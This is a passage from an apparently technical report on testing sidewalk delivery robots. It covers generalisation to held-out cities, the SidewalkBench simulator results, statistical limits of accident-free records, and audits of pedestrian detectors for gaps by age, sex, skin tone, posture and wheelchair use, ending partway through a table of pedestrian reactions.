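Each score needs a reference, because the held-out city may be harder than the training city. The benchmark in *CityGen* (2026) tests two models on Boston, comparing one trained only on Singapore with a reference model trained on both cities. Ideally, the reference model would train on the same amount of data as the other model, and on different districts of the held-out city from those in the test, so that remembering the test streets can't raise its score.

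That caution applies to an experiment in which Poh and colleagues removed every Pittsburgh scene from NAVSIM's original training set. DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser then scored about 11 points lower on Pittsburgh scenes and less than one point lower in the other cities. Ego-MLP, which uses no camera images and can't recognise a place, lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh. The 11-point drop probably overstates how unfamiliar Pittsburgh was to the models, because the versions used for comparison had mostly trained on the same streets that were in the test.

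Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, had earlier left Pittsburgh out of the training data and found no loss in performance. Their model, DrivoR, scored 39.0 on Pittsburgh when it had trained there and 42.7 when it hadn't. In a driving simulator, leaving two of the towns out of training changed its score from 61.0 to 61.2.

The most likely explanation is the kind of test. For Pittsburgh, Löwens and colleagues used a test that includes artificial views from positions off the recorded route, where remembering the route is presumably less useful. On the recorded part of the same test, Poh and colleagues' own two models lost even more than before, 19.4 and 15.9 points. But they didn't repeat the experiment with DrivoR, so the model may also explain part of the difference. A company can't assume either result for its own policy, so it has to test the policy in a city left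 out of training.

### The worst city

The mean over the held-out cities is a rough estimate of how a typical launch might go, but a company's next launch is in one particular place. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) gives an example from cars. Researchers trained a model called SparseDrive only on data from Boston and tested it in three districts of Singapore without adaptation.

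| District | Average distance from the recorded path | Planned paths that hit something |
|---|---|---|
| Boston (home) | 0.61 m | 0.01% |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 0.51% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.45% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.10% |

The mean collision rate for Singapore is about 0.35%, which describes none of the three districts well. The model's plans collide more than four times as often in One-North as in Queenstown, even though their distance from the recorded path is almost the same in both districts.

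If the next city comes from the same pool as the *K* held-out ones, it is equally likely to take any place when all of them are ranked by how well the robot does. The chance that the robot does worse there than in every held-out city is therefore 1/(*K* + 1). With six held-out cities that is 1 in 7, or about 14%, and with 20 it is about 5%. The chance is higher for a company moving from easy cities to harder ones.

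The worst result is also partly bad luck. Suppose a robot's true success rate is 90% in all ten cities, and it gets 100 trials in each. The lowest measured success rate will still be around 85% on average. An engineer should repeat the test in the worst city on new streets before looking for a cause.

### Why the policy has to drive

Engineers can run all the tests described so far as open-loop tests, which compare the policy's planned movements with recorded ones without letting it drive. These tests take little effort to run, and a bad result in a held-out city is reason enough to stop, but a good result is much weaker evidence that the policy can drive there. NAVSIM is a borderline case because it simulates each plan for a few seconds. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes the first version of NAVSIM as open-loop because the policy plans only once and gets no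 feedback.

Löwens and colleagues showed how much such a test can miss. They replaced DrivoR's live camera images with stored representations of the same place from earlier drives. The model still received the car's current speed, acceleration and a driving command, but it couldn't see the traffic around the car. It scored 91.1 on NAVSIM, compared with 93.7 with cameras.

Both versions then drove whole routes in a simulator, a closed-loop test in which every movement changes what comes next. The version without live images completed 9.5% of the routes successfully, and the version with cameras completed 30.5%. Recorded scenes often begin with the car already braking, so the shortcut of continuing the current motion works well on them. On the simulated routes, the car starts from a standstill, and the model has to detect the reason for braking by itself.

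Open-loop measures can also disagree with each other. When the FlowPilot team retrained eight policies on the same sidewalk data, S2E had the smallest error (0.46) by a measure that uses only the closest of several proposed paths. It came second to last by a simpler distance measure (1.73, against 1.04 for FlowPilot), and neither score measures how often the robot will need help.

### SidewalkBench

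*SidewalkBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, June 2026) is a closed-loop test for sidewalk robots in which a simulated four-wheeled delivery robot drives through streets. A program assembles most of the streets from straight stretches, curves and junctions, with randomly chosen surfaces and objects. The rest are 11 scans of real street blocks.

The benchmark has 330 basic scenarios of 10 to 20 metres without pedestrians, 800 scenarios with pedestrians, and 105 long routes of more than 100 metres each. On the long routes, the simulator counts each failure and then puts the robot back on course. The robot fails when it collides with something, leaves the sidewalk, or freezes.

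Liu and colleagues tested nine models. Five are general navigation models, trained on mixed data. The other four learned from remotely driven sidewalk robots, with between 50 and 1,000 hours of data. The one with the most data, OpenPilot, is a driver-assistance program for cars that the team retrained for sidewalks. These are the results on the generated streets:

| Model | Sidewalk data | Straight | Curve | Crosswalk | Failures per 100 m, long routes |
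|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViNT | general | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 25.24 |
| NoMaD | general | 14.4% | 11.2% | 26.6% | 8.70 |
| MBRA | general | 32.4% | 0.2% | 35.2% | 7.10 |
| CityWalker | general | 2.0% | 1.6% | 12.6% | 11.10 |
| InternVLA-N1 | general | 20.0% | 3.0% | 3.2% | 12.92 |
| MIMIC | 50 hours | 60.2% | 43.6% | 76.8% | 1.41 |
| S2E | 100 hours | 68.4% | 33.4% | 63.2% | 2.36 |
| FlowPilot | 300 hours | 66.8% | 55.4% | 71.8% | 1.34 |
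| OpenPilot | 1,000 hours | 81.8% | 71.4% | 95.2% | 0.68 |

Every sidewalk model beat every general model in every column. The ranking among the sidewalk models was less consistent. MIMIC used half as much data as S2E but did better on curves, crosswalks and long routes.

The crosswalk results also depend on how success is measured. NoMaD covered 94.4% of the crosswalk route on average but reached the goal only 26.6% of the time. Many of the models had trouble finding the ramp at the far side. A robot that crosses nearly the whole road but can't get off it is stuck in a bad place, so for crosswalks a company should look at success rates before route completion.

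### Robots and simulated pedestrians

In the pedestrian scenarios, one or more people behave in a set way once the robot comes near. The averages below cover all nine models.

| What the pedestrian does | Average success | MIMIC | OpenPilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pedestrian (reference) | 38.5% | 60.2% | 81.8% |
| Stands in the way | 32.3% | 31.4% | 83.0% |
| Talks in a group | 17.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |
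| Queues | 12.3% | 2.8% | 35.0% |
| Walks head-on at the robot | 17.4% | 2.6% | 16.4% |
| Cuts across its path | 19.8% | 65.2% | 34.8% |
| Overtakes it | 43.2% | 93.6% | 95.2% |
| Shares a crosswalk with it | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gestures for it to stop | 1.7% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

MIMIC succeeded in 93.6% of runs when a pedestrian overtook it, but in only 2.6% when one met it head-on, and it hit the pedestrian in 96.6% of the head-on runs. A robot that is being overtaken can usually carry on as before, which is what most of MIMIC's training recordings show. It has to do something else when someone walks straight at it.

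OpenPilot has a similar weakness despite having twenty times as much data, and it hit a pedestrian in 99.8% of its runs on the shared crosswalk. S2E did best in head-on encounters, at 43.8%. A company that chose a policy by its average result or its record on long routes could easily pick one that does badly in the encounter most common on a narrow sidewalk.

Some comparisons in the table are less reliable than they look. Both MIMIC and OpenPilot did better with an overtaking pedestrian than with no pedestrian. A pedestrian is unlikely to make the same street easier unless the policy follows the person ahead, so the two sets of scenes probably differ in other ways, such as the number of obstacles. That makes it hard to say how much of any drop from the reference row comes from the pedestrian.

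The collision rates can also mislead, because a robot that leaves the sidewalk early may never reach the pedestrian. ViNT hit the head-on pedestrian in just 0.2% of runs, but it almost never completed even an empty street, so it had most likely left the sidewalk before it met anyone. InternVLA-N1, a large model that takes instructions in words, hit the pedestrian in only 8.4% of runs, against 45.6% for S2E. Liu and colleagues suggest that models of this type may be useful for reasoning about social situations. But InternVLA-N1 completed only 20% of the empty straight streets, so its collision rate may be low partly because it often failed to reach the pedestrian. A fairer rate would count only the runs in which the robot reached the pedestrian.

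CityWalker's score of 11.6% on the stop gesture, the best of the nine models, is also open to doubt. On the long routes it froze 2.62 times per 100 metres, far more often than any other model, so some of its stops in front of a person with a raised hand may have been coincidence.

### The long routes

OpenPilot had the best long-route result, with 0.68 failures per 100 metres on the generated streets. Just under half of these were collisions. At that rate, a 2 km delivery, which Liu and colleagues take as typical, would involve 13.6 takeovers.

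The paper converts 13.6 takeovers over 2 km to 32.6 interventions per hour, which doesn't match the speed it reports for the model. At that speed, 1.19 metres per second, 2 km takes 28 minutes, which gives about 29 interventions per hour. The higher rate would require a speed of about 1.33 metres per second. The difference doesn't matter in practice, since an operator would have to step in about every two minutes either way. If failures are independent, the robot would have to fail about 130 times less often to finish nine in ten 2 km deliveries without help.

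OpenPilot's rate of 0.74 on the scanned streets is only weak confirmation, because it seems to rest on very few failures. All the rates published for the scanned routes are multiples of about 0.184, as they would be if the five routes totalled about 540 metres and each model drove them once. OpenPilot's 0.74 would then represent four failures, and the 0.92 of both S2E and FlowPilot would represent five. The generated routes total about 36 km, so the figure of 0.68 rests on roughly 245 failures.

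### What the benchmark measures

A policy can score low on SidewalkBench because it generalises badly to new streets, or because it handles simulated images badly but would cope with the real street. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this gap between simulation and reality, and their results can't cleanly separate the two causes. Models that did well on the generated streets also tended to do well on the scans, which is somewhat reassuring, although a scan is still a simulation. A little evidence also comes from outside the simulator. Before extra training, FlowPilot failed all ten real trials at a crosswalk with pedestrians, after succeeding in 13.6% of the simulated ones.

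The benchmark doesn't test policies on held-out cities, so a policy could do well on it and still have trouble in Boston. Its generated streets aren't from any real city, and the paper describes the scans by size and type of block, not by city.

The pedestrians follow rules that force the robot to react. The head-on walker keeps heading for the robot's position, and the simulator adjusts the crossing pedestrian's speed so that a robot that doesn't slow down will hit them. Many real people would step aside, so MIMIC's 2.6% doesn't estimate how often it would hit someone on the street. It does show that the policy relies on the other person to avoid the collision, which is a serious weakness if that person is blind or looking at a phone.

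The test setup also put the general models at a disadvantage, which probably explains some of the gap between them and the sidewalk models. To keep the comparison fair to models that take no goal, the team gave models that steer toward a point a random target a few metres ahead and up to 2 metres to either side. ViNT had to explore without a goal. However, the simulator waits for each model's output, which helps slow models such as InternVLA-N1.

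Three of the seven authors list an affiliation with Coco, whose fleet collects sidewalk data, and the finding that these data matter most suits the company. But a result of 29 takeovers an hour does little to promote autonomous delivery.

The main table alone can't support that finding. OpenPilot had the most data, but it also received 20 images per second, compared with 5 for the other sidewalk models, and has a different architecture. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues retrained OpenPilot on smaller amounts of data and ViNT on 300 hours of sidewalk data.

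| Model | Sidewalk data | Basic routes, average completion | Failures per 100 m, long routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPilot | 10 hours | 73.7% | 7.57 |
| OpenPilot | 100 hours | 81.9% | 2.59 |
| OpenPilot | 300 hours | 84.8% | 1.80 |
| OpenPilot | 1,000 hours | 91.1% | 0.68 |
| ViNT | 300 hours | 85.9% | 1.24 |

Training on sidewalk data cut ViNT's failures from 25.24 to 1.24 per 100 metres. With OpenPilot's architecture and camera rate fixed, failures roughly halved each time the training data quadrupled. The researchers call the effect of architecture marginal, which seems a little strong, because ViNT had about 30% fewer failures than OpenPilot after training on the same 300 hours of data.

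The experiment also doesn't show whether the difference came from more hours or more places. A thousand hours of fleet recordings very probably cover more streets, and perhaps more cities, than ten hours do. To find out, the team would have to compare 300 hours from one city with 300 hours from ten cities.

### Trials on real streets

Few studies have tested one policy on real sidewalks in several cities. *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) probably comes closest. It used small sidewalk robots in different countries. The robots sent camera images over the internet to a computer that ran the policy and returned commands. The test routes had 30 segments in total, and the paper gives a 95% confidence interval for each success rate.

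Those intervals matter with so few trials. If a policy completed 24 of 30 segments, the same method would give a range of 61% to 92%. Results for single cities would be even less certain, since a robot that completes all five of its segments in one city could have a true success rate as low as 55%. A company would need about 200 trials in each of two cities to tell a 90% success rate in one from an 80% success rate in the other.

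Other street trials are smaller. A trial of MIMIC by He and colleagues covered four environments. In *EgoWalk* (2025), a fine-tuned ViNT succeeded in eight of nine runs (0.89) across three unfamiliar environments. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 52%. *RIWANav* (2026) reports that its urban navigation policy worked on several real routes but still needs broader evaluation across cities.

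*UrbanVerse* (2025) offers a rough comparison for SidewalkBench's failure rate. It trained a policy in simulation and tested it on 16 unfamiliar real routes, averaging 24.6 metres, with a Coco robot and a four-legged one. The Coco robot also made a 337-metre trip during which a person intervened twice, or 0.59 times per 100 metres. That is close to OpenPilot's 0.68 in simulation, but the two policies are different, and with only two interventions, UrbanVerse's true rate could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 2.1.

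### What a clean record proves

Failures as frequent as those in SidewalkBench show up in a short test. Serious accidents are much rarer, and a company will often have only a long record without any to point to. Suppose accidents happen independently at a constant rate *r* per mile. The chance of seeing none in *n* miles is

P(no accidents) = e^(−*rn*)

The probability of seeing no accidents in *n* miles falls below 5% when the accident rate per mile, *r*, is greater than ln(20)/*n*, or about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no accidents in 1 million miles, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3 per million miles.

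The bound holds only for the same mix of streets. Suppose 1% of those miles passed glass bus shelters. The record then contains 10,000 miles of such streets, and the upper bound for them is 3/10,000, or 300 accidents per million miles. The robot may be just as safe there as anywhere else, but we can't rule out from this record an accident rate up to a hundred times the overall bound.

The same reasoning gives a bound for a new city. The worst case consistent with the record is that all the risk lies on streets with shelters. In that case, if shelters line 10% of the miles in the new city instead of 1%, the risk per mile would be ten times as high, and the bound would rise from 3 to 30 per million miles. The record gives no bound for a feature that never occurred in the old cities.

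A pilot in the new city provides evidence slowly. After 6,000 miles without an accident, the upper bound on the accident rate is still 500 per million miles. The record also covers only one version of the software and, like Serve's completion rate, leaves out interventions by remote operators. These are more frequent than accidents, so tracking them can reveal problems sooner.

### Predicting failures with a video model

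An engineer who can't test a robot on every kind of street could try to generate the missing ones. The Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind tested this idea on robot arms in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). The team took Veo, a model that generates video, and trained it further on robot recordings so that it could predict what the robot's four cameras would see next from a picture of the scene and a series of arm movements.

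The policy then receives the generated images and chooses its next movements, and Veo generates the images that follow. To test the policy under distribution shift, the team used an image-editing model to change the first image. They added a coloured cloth as a new background, put a small or large soft toy on the table, or gave the arm an unfamiliar object to handle. They also set up the same scenes with real objects and ran the policies there. The whole study includes more than 1,600 real trials.

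For their strongest policy, the video model predicted that the soft toys would matter least, the new background more, and the unfamiliar object most. Real trials produced the same order. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but it covers only a handful of conditions, so it is weaker evidence than it sounds. The team also measured how badly the model misranked conditions. For each condition, they looked at the others it had been ranked against in the wrong order and took the largest real difference in success rate. The average of these differences was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the ranking was good but not perfect.

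The predicted success rates were consistently lower than the real ones, so the method can be trusted to identify which change hurts performance most, but not to estimate how often the robot will fail. The videos also showed how the policy failed. When instructed to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a banana, a more familiar object.

A sidewalk company could edit its Los Angeles recordings to add snow, tram tracks or a glass shelter, then send its test robots first to real streets with the conditions they handled worst in the generated video. This study does not show that the method works on sidewalks. Its episodes lasted eight seconds, the robot arms stayed at a table, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere in the generated video. On a sidewalk, the video model would also have to predict how pedestrians respond to the robot. If it learned this from recordings of Los Angeles,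 the pedestrians it generates for Boston may well move like people in Los Angeles.

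## Testing whether the robot detects every kind of pedestrian

The average miss rate depends very little on how well a robot detects rare groups. If one pedestrian in 500 uses a wheelchair, missing every wheelchair user raises the overall miss rate by at most 0.2 percentage points. Auditors therefore have to compute the miss rate for each group separately. Researchers have done this for children, women, people with dark skin and people in various postures, mostly with images from car cameras. Auditors also need a separate test of how the robot behaves toward the people it does detect.

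### How an audit works

The auditor starts with images in which people have drawn a box around each pedestrian, then labels each pedestrian as a child or adult, male or female, light- or dark-skinned, standing or walking, and with or without a wheelchair or cane. Two people should label the images independently, because their disagreements show which cases are doubtful. The auditor then runs the detector on the images and compares its boxes with the hand-drawn ones. A pedestrian usually counts as detected if the overlap between the two boxes is more than half of the total area they cover.

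Wheelchairs complicate the overlap rule. If the labelled box includes the chair but the detector's box covers only the upper body, the person may count as missed even though the robot would probably stop. If the labelled box excludes the chair, the detector can pass the audit without detecting the footrests that stick out in front.

A gap between two groups can have several causes, and the auditor can separate some of them by comparing people who are similar in other ways, such as apparent size. Suppose a detector misses 40% of people who appear less than 100 pixels tall and 10% of taller ones, whatever their age. If 80% of the children and 20% of the adults are under 100 pixels, the detector misses 34% of the children and 16% of the adults. The gap disappears when the auditor compares children and adults in the same size range. The auditor can check lighting and occlusion the same way, by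 comparing the groups only in night images or only among fully visible people.

The adjusted gap helps an engineer find the cause, but it understates the danger. A child looks smaller than an adult at the same distance, so matching them by height in pixels compares a nearby child with a more distant adult. The robot has to stop for both at the same distance, so a safety audit should match them by distance.

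### Children and adults

The most detailed audit by age is *Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023), published in a journal in 2025 as *Bias Behind the Wheel*. It tests eight detectors on 8,311 images from four datasets: CityPersons, the day and night parts of EuroCity Persons, and BDD100k. The researchers labelled 20,115 pedestrians as adults or children. They excluded anyone less than 50 pixels tall or more than slightly occluded, so the results don't cover a child half hidden behind a parked car.

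| Detector | Built for | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | all objects | 12.7% | 42.5% |
| RetinaNet | all objects | 14.3% | 44.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | all objects | 5.2% | 26.1% |
| Cascade R-CNN | all objects | 5.1% | 26.6% |
| ALFNet | pedestrians | 36.4% | 53.5% |
| CSP | pedestrians | 37.5% | 50.4% |
| MGAN | pedestrians | 33.2% | 46.5% |
| PRNet | pedestrians | 44.4% | 61.3% |

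The adult figures here come from a random 80% of the adults. Across all the adults, the eight detectors missed 23.75% on average, compared with 43.89% of the children. The paper's abstract reports this difference of 20.14 percentage points as "20.14%". In relative terms, the miss rate for children was about 85% higher.

A company shouldn't choose a detector by the size of its gap. CSP has the smallest gap in the table, 13 points, but it misses half of the children. Faster R-CNN has a gap of 21 points but misses only about a quarter of them, so it is much safer for children.

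An earlier audit, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019), found the same pattern. Brandão labelled the test images of the INRIA Person Dataset and used published results for 33 detection methods. Of these, 27 had higher miss rates for children than for adults, including all of the 24 best. The paper gives the average difference as "0.04 percentage points", but it must mean 4 percentage points, because the miss rate for children was 1.3 times that for adults. The agreement among methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they were all tested on the same few children. Only 7% of the 589 labelled pedestrians were children, or about 41, and most of the methods could miss the same child because of an odd posture.

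Brandão suggests that the best methods may be overfitting to datasets full of adults. He also gives two rival explanations, that children look smaller and that they run, play and bend down more. Li and colleagues favour size, and their finding that children and undetected pedestrians both tend to have smaller bounding boxes fits that explanation. But they don't compare children and adults of the same size, so they don't show how much of the detection gap between the two groups remains once size is accounted for.

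They also tested whether the shortage of children in their data had distorted the result, by discarding up to 80% of the adults. The gap hardly changed, as expected, since a random sample of adults has about the same miss rate as all of them. The check doesn't show whether the detectors saw too few children in training. An engineer could test more directly whether size explains the gap by shrinking pictures of adults until they are as small as the children. If the detector then misses the adults as often as the children, size is probably enough to explain the gap. If it still detects the adults better, training on more pictures of children may help.

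### Sex and skin tone

Li and colleagues found an average gap of 1.19 points between men and women and 0.44 points between people with light and dark skin. Only BDD100k had skin-tone labels, 2,724 light and 789 dark. With samples of that size, chance alone could produce a difference of three or four points, so the result rules out a large average gap between skin tones but not a small one.

An earlier version of the paper reported a much larger gap for skin tone. In that version, the detectors missed 38.58% of pedestrians with dark skin and 31.05% of those with light skin, a difference of 7.52 percentage points before rounding. Two detectors accounted for almost all of that difference.

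| Detectors, earlier version | Light skin missed | Dark skin missed |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 8.08% | 38.78% |
| RetinaNet | 10.76% | 38.78% |
| Average of the other six | 38.27% | 38.51% |

Two different detectors are unlikely to miss exactly the same share of dark-skinned pedestrians by chance, while Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN missed only about 4%. In the later version, YOLOX misses between 2% and 5% of them, depending on image contrast. The results for children also changed for all four general detectors but stayed identical for the four pedestrian detectors. The researchers evidently reran the general detectors or reprocessed their output, and a fault in the earlier processing is the most likely source of the 7.52 points. Anyone citing this work on skin tone should therefore check which version the number comes from.

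### Darkness, contrast and rain

The gap in miss rate between children and adults was 22.45 points by day and 25.48 points at night. Li and colleagues conclude that darkness makes the bias worse, but their night data seem to include only 71 children, since every miss rate they published for children at night is a multiple of 1/71. A miss rate based on 71 children is uncertain by about 11 points in either direction, so the three-point increase could easily be due to chance.

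The four pedestrian detectors, whose results did not change between versions, don't show the increase. They missed 29.5% of adults and 49.3% of children by day, and 62.7% of adults and 80.3% of children at night. An auditor who looked only at the gap between adults and children, which narrowed from 20 to 18 points at night, would see an improvement even though the detectors missed four out of five children.

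The evidence for a difference between men and women at night is better, because the night images contain more than 2,500 people labeled by sex. The same four detectors missed women and men about equally often by day, but missed women 4.2 percentage points more often at night. In the final version, six of the eight detectors had a statistically significant gap at night. Nobody has established the cause, which could be another difference between the men and women in these images, such as height or clothing.

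Contrast had no consistent effect on the gap between the miss rates for children and adults. The gap was 18.3 percentage points in the lowest-contrast images, 21.1 in the middle group and 18.1 in the highest. Rain raised the average miss rate from 17.9% to 29.1% for adults and from 39.2% to 50.6% for children, which left the gap almost unchanged. Li and colleagues mention that three of the four pedestrian detectors no longer had a statistically significant gap in the rain. But the rainy images seem to have included only 20 children, and with so few, even a gap of more than 20 points can be statistically insignificant.

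### Posture and hidden legs

Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, had far more people to work with: 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The dataset marks 17 points on each body, such as the knees and wrists, and records which of them are hidden. A program could therefore label everyone's posture automatically. These are the average gaps for eight detectors:

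| Harder to detect | Easier to detect | Gap in miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Legs together | legs apart or knee bent | 6.8 points |
| Arms straight | an elbow bent | 4.9 points |
| Seen from the side | seen from behind | 6.3 points |
| Seen from the side | seen from the front | 3.0 points |
| Hip, knee or ankle hidden | same joint visible | 21.1 points |
| Shoulder, elbow or wrist hidden | same joint visible | 12.2 points |
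| Eye, ear or nose hidden | same feature visible | 4.7 points |

Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated the comparison for people who appeared more than 110 pixels tall in the images. Every gap had the same direction and roughly the same size, so the gaps can't be explained by people appearing small.

A shortage of examples doesn't obviously explain these differences in detection either. About 75% of the pedestrians had straight arms, yet the detectors missed them more often than those with bent arms. Side views were slightly more common than back views but were still harder to detect. These frequencies come from the test images, and the training images may differ, but people on European streets presumably hold their arms in much the same way in both. A simpler explanation is that a person standing side-on with legs together and arms down has a narrow outline that is easier to confuse with a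 pole.

The gaps also depend on the confidence threshold, the score above which the robot treats a detection as real. With a threshold of 0.25, the detector F2DNet missed 11.4% of all pedestrians, and the gap between pedestrians with their legs together and those with their legs apart was 2.9 percentage points. With a threshold of 0.75, it missed 39.5%, and the gap was 10.8 points. With a lower threshold, the robot detects more people but also stops for more things that aren't people, so a company may be tempted to raise the threshold. The audit has to use the threshold that the robot uses on the street.

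An auditor also has to repeat the whole audit after every round of training. Fine-tuning one general detector, YOLOv12-S, on images from CityPersons cut the gap for pedestrians with their legs together from 12.6 to 6.8 points at the 0.75 threshold, but widened the gap between side and back views from 7.7 to 11.5 points.

### Wheelchairs, scooters and canes

None of these three audits labelled mobility aids. Li and colleagues list disability among the attributes that are hard to identify consistently from a car's camera. That is true of disability in general, but an auditor can label a wheelchair, scooter or cane without judging whether the person is disabled.

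The available evidence about wheelchair users is anecdotal. *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in AVs*, by the American disability rights organisation DREDF, reports that a researcher tested a model with images of a friend who pushes herself backward in her wheelchair with her feet. The model did not recognise her as a person and indicated that the vehicle should continue through the intersection, where it would have hit her.

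The researcher is probably Jutta Treviranus of OCAD University in Toronto. Her article *Start Your Machine Learning Engines and Race to the Edge!* describes a friend with cerebral palsy who gets around the city this way, faster than most people walk and on a path that can look erratic. The friend in the article is a man named Adam. She may have had two such friends in mind, or the story may have changed as others retold it.

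The story shows a kind of failure that an audit should look for. Nearly everyone in the training data moves in the direction they face, so a person who faces one way and moves the other may confuse any software that uses orientation to predict a person's path. But the story concerns one person and an unnamed model, so it gives no miss rate. It can't show whether the model would have failed with a wheelchair user moving forward, or how often it failed with people on foot.

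The posture results give another reason to measure this. Hidden legs raised the miss rate more than anything else in that study, and a wheelchair, scooter or walking frame can hide part of the user's legs. A hidden ankle raised the miss rate by about 6 points for Cascade R-CNN but about 33 for YOLOv12-S before fine-tuning. These results don't show how often a company's own detector misses wheelchair users, because a chair also makes a person wider and adds large, distinctive wheels, which could make detection easier.

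### From single images to encounters

All the miss rates above are for single images, but a robot usually sees the same person many times as it approaches. Brandão notes that this may give it a better chance of detecting them. Suppose a detector misses 20% of adults and 40% of children in each image, and that its errors are independent. The chance of missing the same person in five images in a row is

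adults: 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.03%, children: 0.4⁵ ≈ 1%

Both risks are now small, but the child's is 32 times the adult's rather than twice. A robot that processes five images per second would take one second to collect the five images.

In practice, errors in successive images are unlikely to be independent, because a dark coat against a dark hedge looks much the same a fifth of a second later. Suppose half of the misses persist, so that the detector misses the same 10% of adults and 20% of children in every image, and the remaining errors are independent. The detector misses about 10% of adults and 20% of children in all five images. Children are again twice as likely as adults to go undetected, but an adult is now about 300 times as likely to go undetected as under independence, and a child about 20 times.

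Since the two assumptions lead to such different risks, an auditor should measure encounters directly by following each pedestrian through the recording and noting how far away the robot was when it first detected them reliably. The auditor can then calculate the share of people in each group whom the robot had not detected by the time it needed to start braking. This is a better measure of risk than the miss rate per image.

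### How many pedestrians an audit needs

The number of people an audit needs depends on how precise the answer has to be. To estimate a miss rate *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, the auditor needs about

*n* = 1.96² · *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

independent cases. For a miss rate of 30% and a margin of 5 points, that is 3.84 × 0.21 / 0.0025, or about 323. If one pedestrian in 500 uses a wheelchair, finding 323 wheelchair users takes a sample of around 160,000 pedestrians. The 30 or so that Coco's 50 hours of recordings might contain would leave a margin of 16 points, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from 14% to 46%.

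Extra images of the same person add little information. If the robot's detection errors on ten images of one person have a correlation of 0.5, those images provide about as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent cases. A wheelchair user who passes the robot's depot every morning can therefore appear in many of a dataset's images without making the estimated detection rate for wheelchair users much more precise.

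A large fleet can record 160,000 pedestrians quickly. If a robot passes 100 people an hour (a guess), this would take about 1,600 robot-hours, and Serve's robots were available for a combined four times that in a single day at the end of 2025. Finding the wheelchair users in the recordings is harder. The search has to use something other than the detector being tested, such as human reviewers or a different model, because the detector would return only the people it had detected, and its measured miss rate would be near zero. Even a different model may miss some of the same kinds of people.

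Paying wheelchair, scooter and cane users to pass the robot on real streets is probably cheaper. They can do so at dusk, in rain, behind café tables, and backward if that is how they travel. A company can make sure that the test includes all of these situations, but it can't learn from the test how common each one is. A margin of 10 points would require 81 people per group. If they all come from one city, the result may not hold in another, where chairs, light and clothing may differ.

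### From car cameras to knee height

None of these miss rates can simply be applied to a sidewalk robot, because results can change a great deal even between two sets of images taken from cars. On BDD100k, which shows American streets, the four pedestrian detectors in the audit by Li and colleagues missed between 43% and 61% of pedestrians with light skin, while the general object detectors Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN missed less than 7%. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested three of the four pedestrian detectors, ALFNet, CSP and MGAN, using copies trained on CityPersons, which shows European streets. If Li and colleagues used similar copies, the high miss rates may well be due to overfitting to an environment, although the two kinds of detector also differ in other ways.

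A robot with cameras near knee height has a very different view from a car's. Children's smaller size may matter less, because a robot meets people at a few metres, where even a toddler is hundreds of pixels tall. At close range, children may even be easier to detect than adults. A camera 50 cm above the ground that sees up to 30 degrees above the horizontal can fit a 1.1-metre child into the picture from about 1 metre away, but a 1.7-metre adult only from about 2.1 metres. Between those distances, the picture shows the whole child but cuts off some or all of the adult's head. Detectors coped fairly well with hidden faces in the posture study, but those people's heads were still in the picture.

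Other differences are likely to make detection harder. A robot's camera is lower than a car's, so prams, dogs and café chairs will more often block its view of people's legs. It also views people from below against the sky, which can make them appear as dark silhouettes. Coco's fisheye lenses bend the outlines of people near the edge of the image.

Robots that also have lidar, like Serve's, may detect people the cameras miss in the dark, since lidar supplies its own light. But Brandão warns that lidar data can be biased too, and none of the three audits measured that bias. The company therefore has to audit the complete system, from the robot's height and with its own sensors, in each kind of place where it will operate.

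## Testing how the robot behaves toward different pedestrians

A robot can detect a wheelchair user and still stop in the only place where she can pass. Observers have repeatedly seen people change their paths to get around delivery robots, which some pedestrians can't do.

### What observers have recorded on the street

Kiwibot, a start-up that makes small delivery robots, ran pilots in Pittsburgh and San José in 2021. For *Sharing the Sidewalk*, Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues (2023) watched the Pittsburgh robots for 25 hours over 16 visits and saw no collisions or near misses. They attributed this to quiet routes and to the robots stopping when somebody came too close and waiting for the person to move. Conditions were also easy, because Kiwibot never sent the robots out in heavy rain or snow and found much of one neighbourhood, Garfield, too difficult because of obstructions and cracked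 or missing sidewalks. The city's records of the whole pilot do include a collision with a seated café customer, which the researchers evidently didn't see.

In San José, graduate students followed the robots at a distance for nine hours downtown and three in a shopping mall. Alexander (2022), in *Robots Among Us*, reports that the robots often stopped and started seemingly at random, and that people walked around them or changed direction far more often than the robots moved around people. The students saw the same general pattern downtown, where the typical pedestrian was an adult, and in the mall, where there were families with small children. The published results don't separate children from adults, so we can't tell from them whether the robots behaved the same way toward both.

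The most detailed numbers come from Northern Arizona University in Flagstaff, where Starship Technologies operates six-wheeled delivery robots. In *Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists*, Gehrke, Russo and colleagues (2022) reviewed 187 hours of video from cameras they had placed at ten busy spots. They counted encounters in which a robot and a person passed through the same spot within five seconds of each other, excluding those that people had started on purpose. They found 201, about one per hour of video, and 169 of them involved a pedestrian.

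They graded each encounter by its post-encroachment time, which is the time between one party leaving the spot and the other arriving. They classed 1.5 seconds or less as dangerous, and 38 of the pedestrian encounters fell in that range. In 12 of those the time was zero, which means that the two collided or that part of the person's body was directly above the robot. This is what the pedestrians did:

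| Pedestrian's reaction | Robot reached the spot first | Pedestrian reached it first |
|---|---|---|
| Swerved | 51 | 54 |
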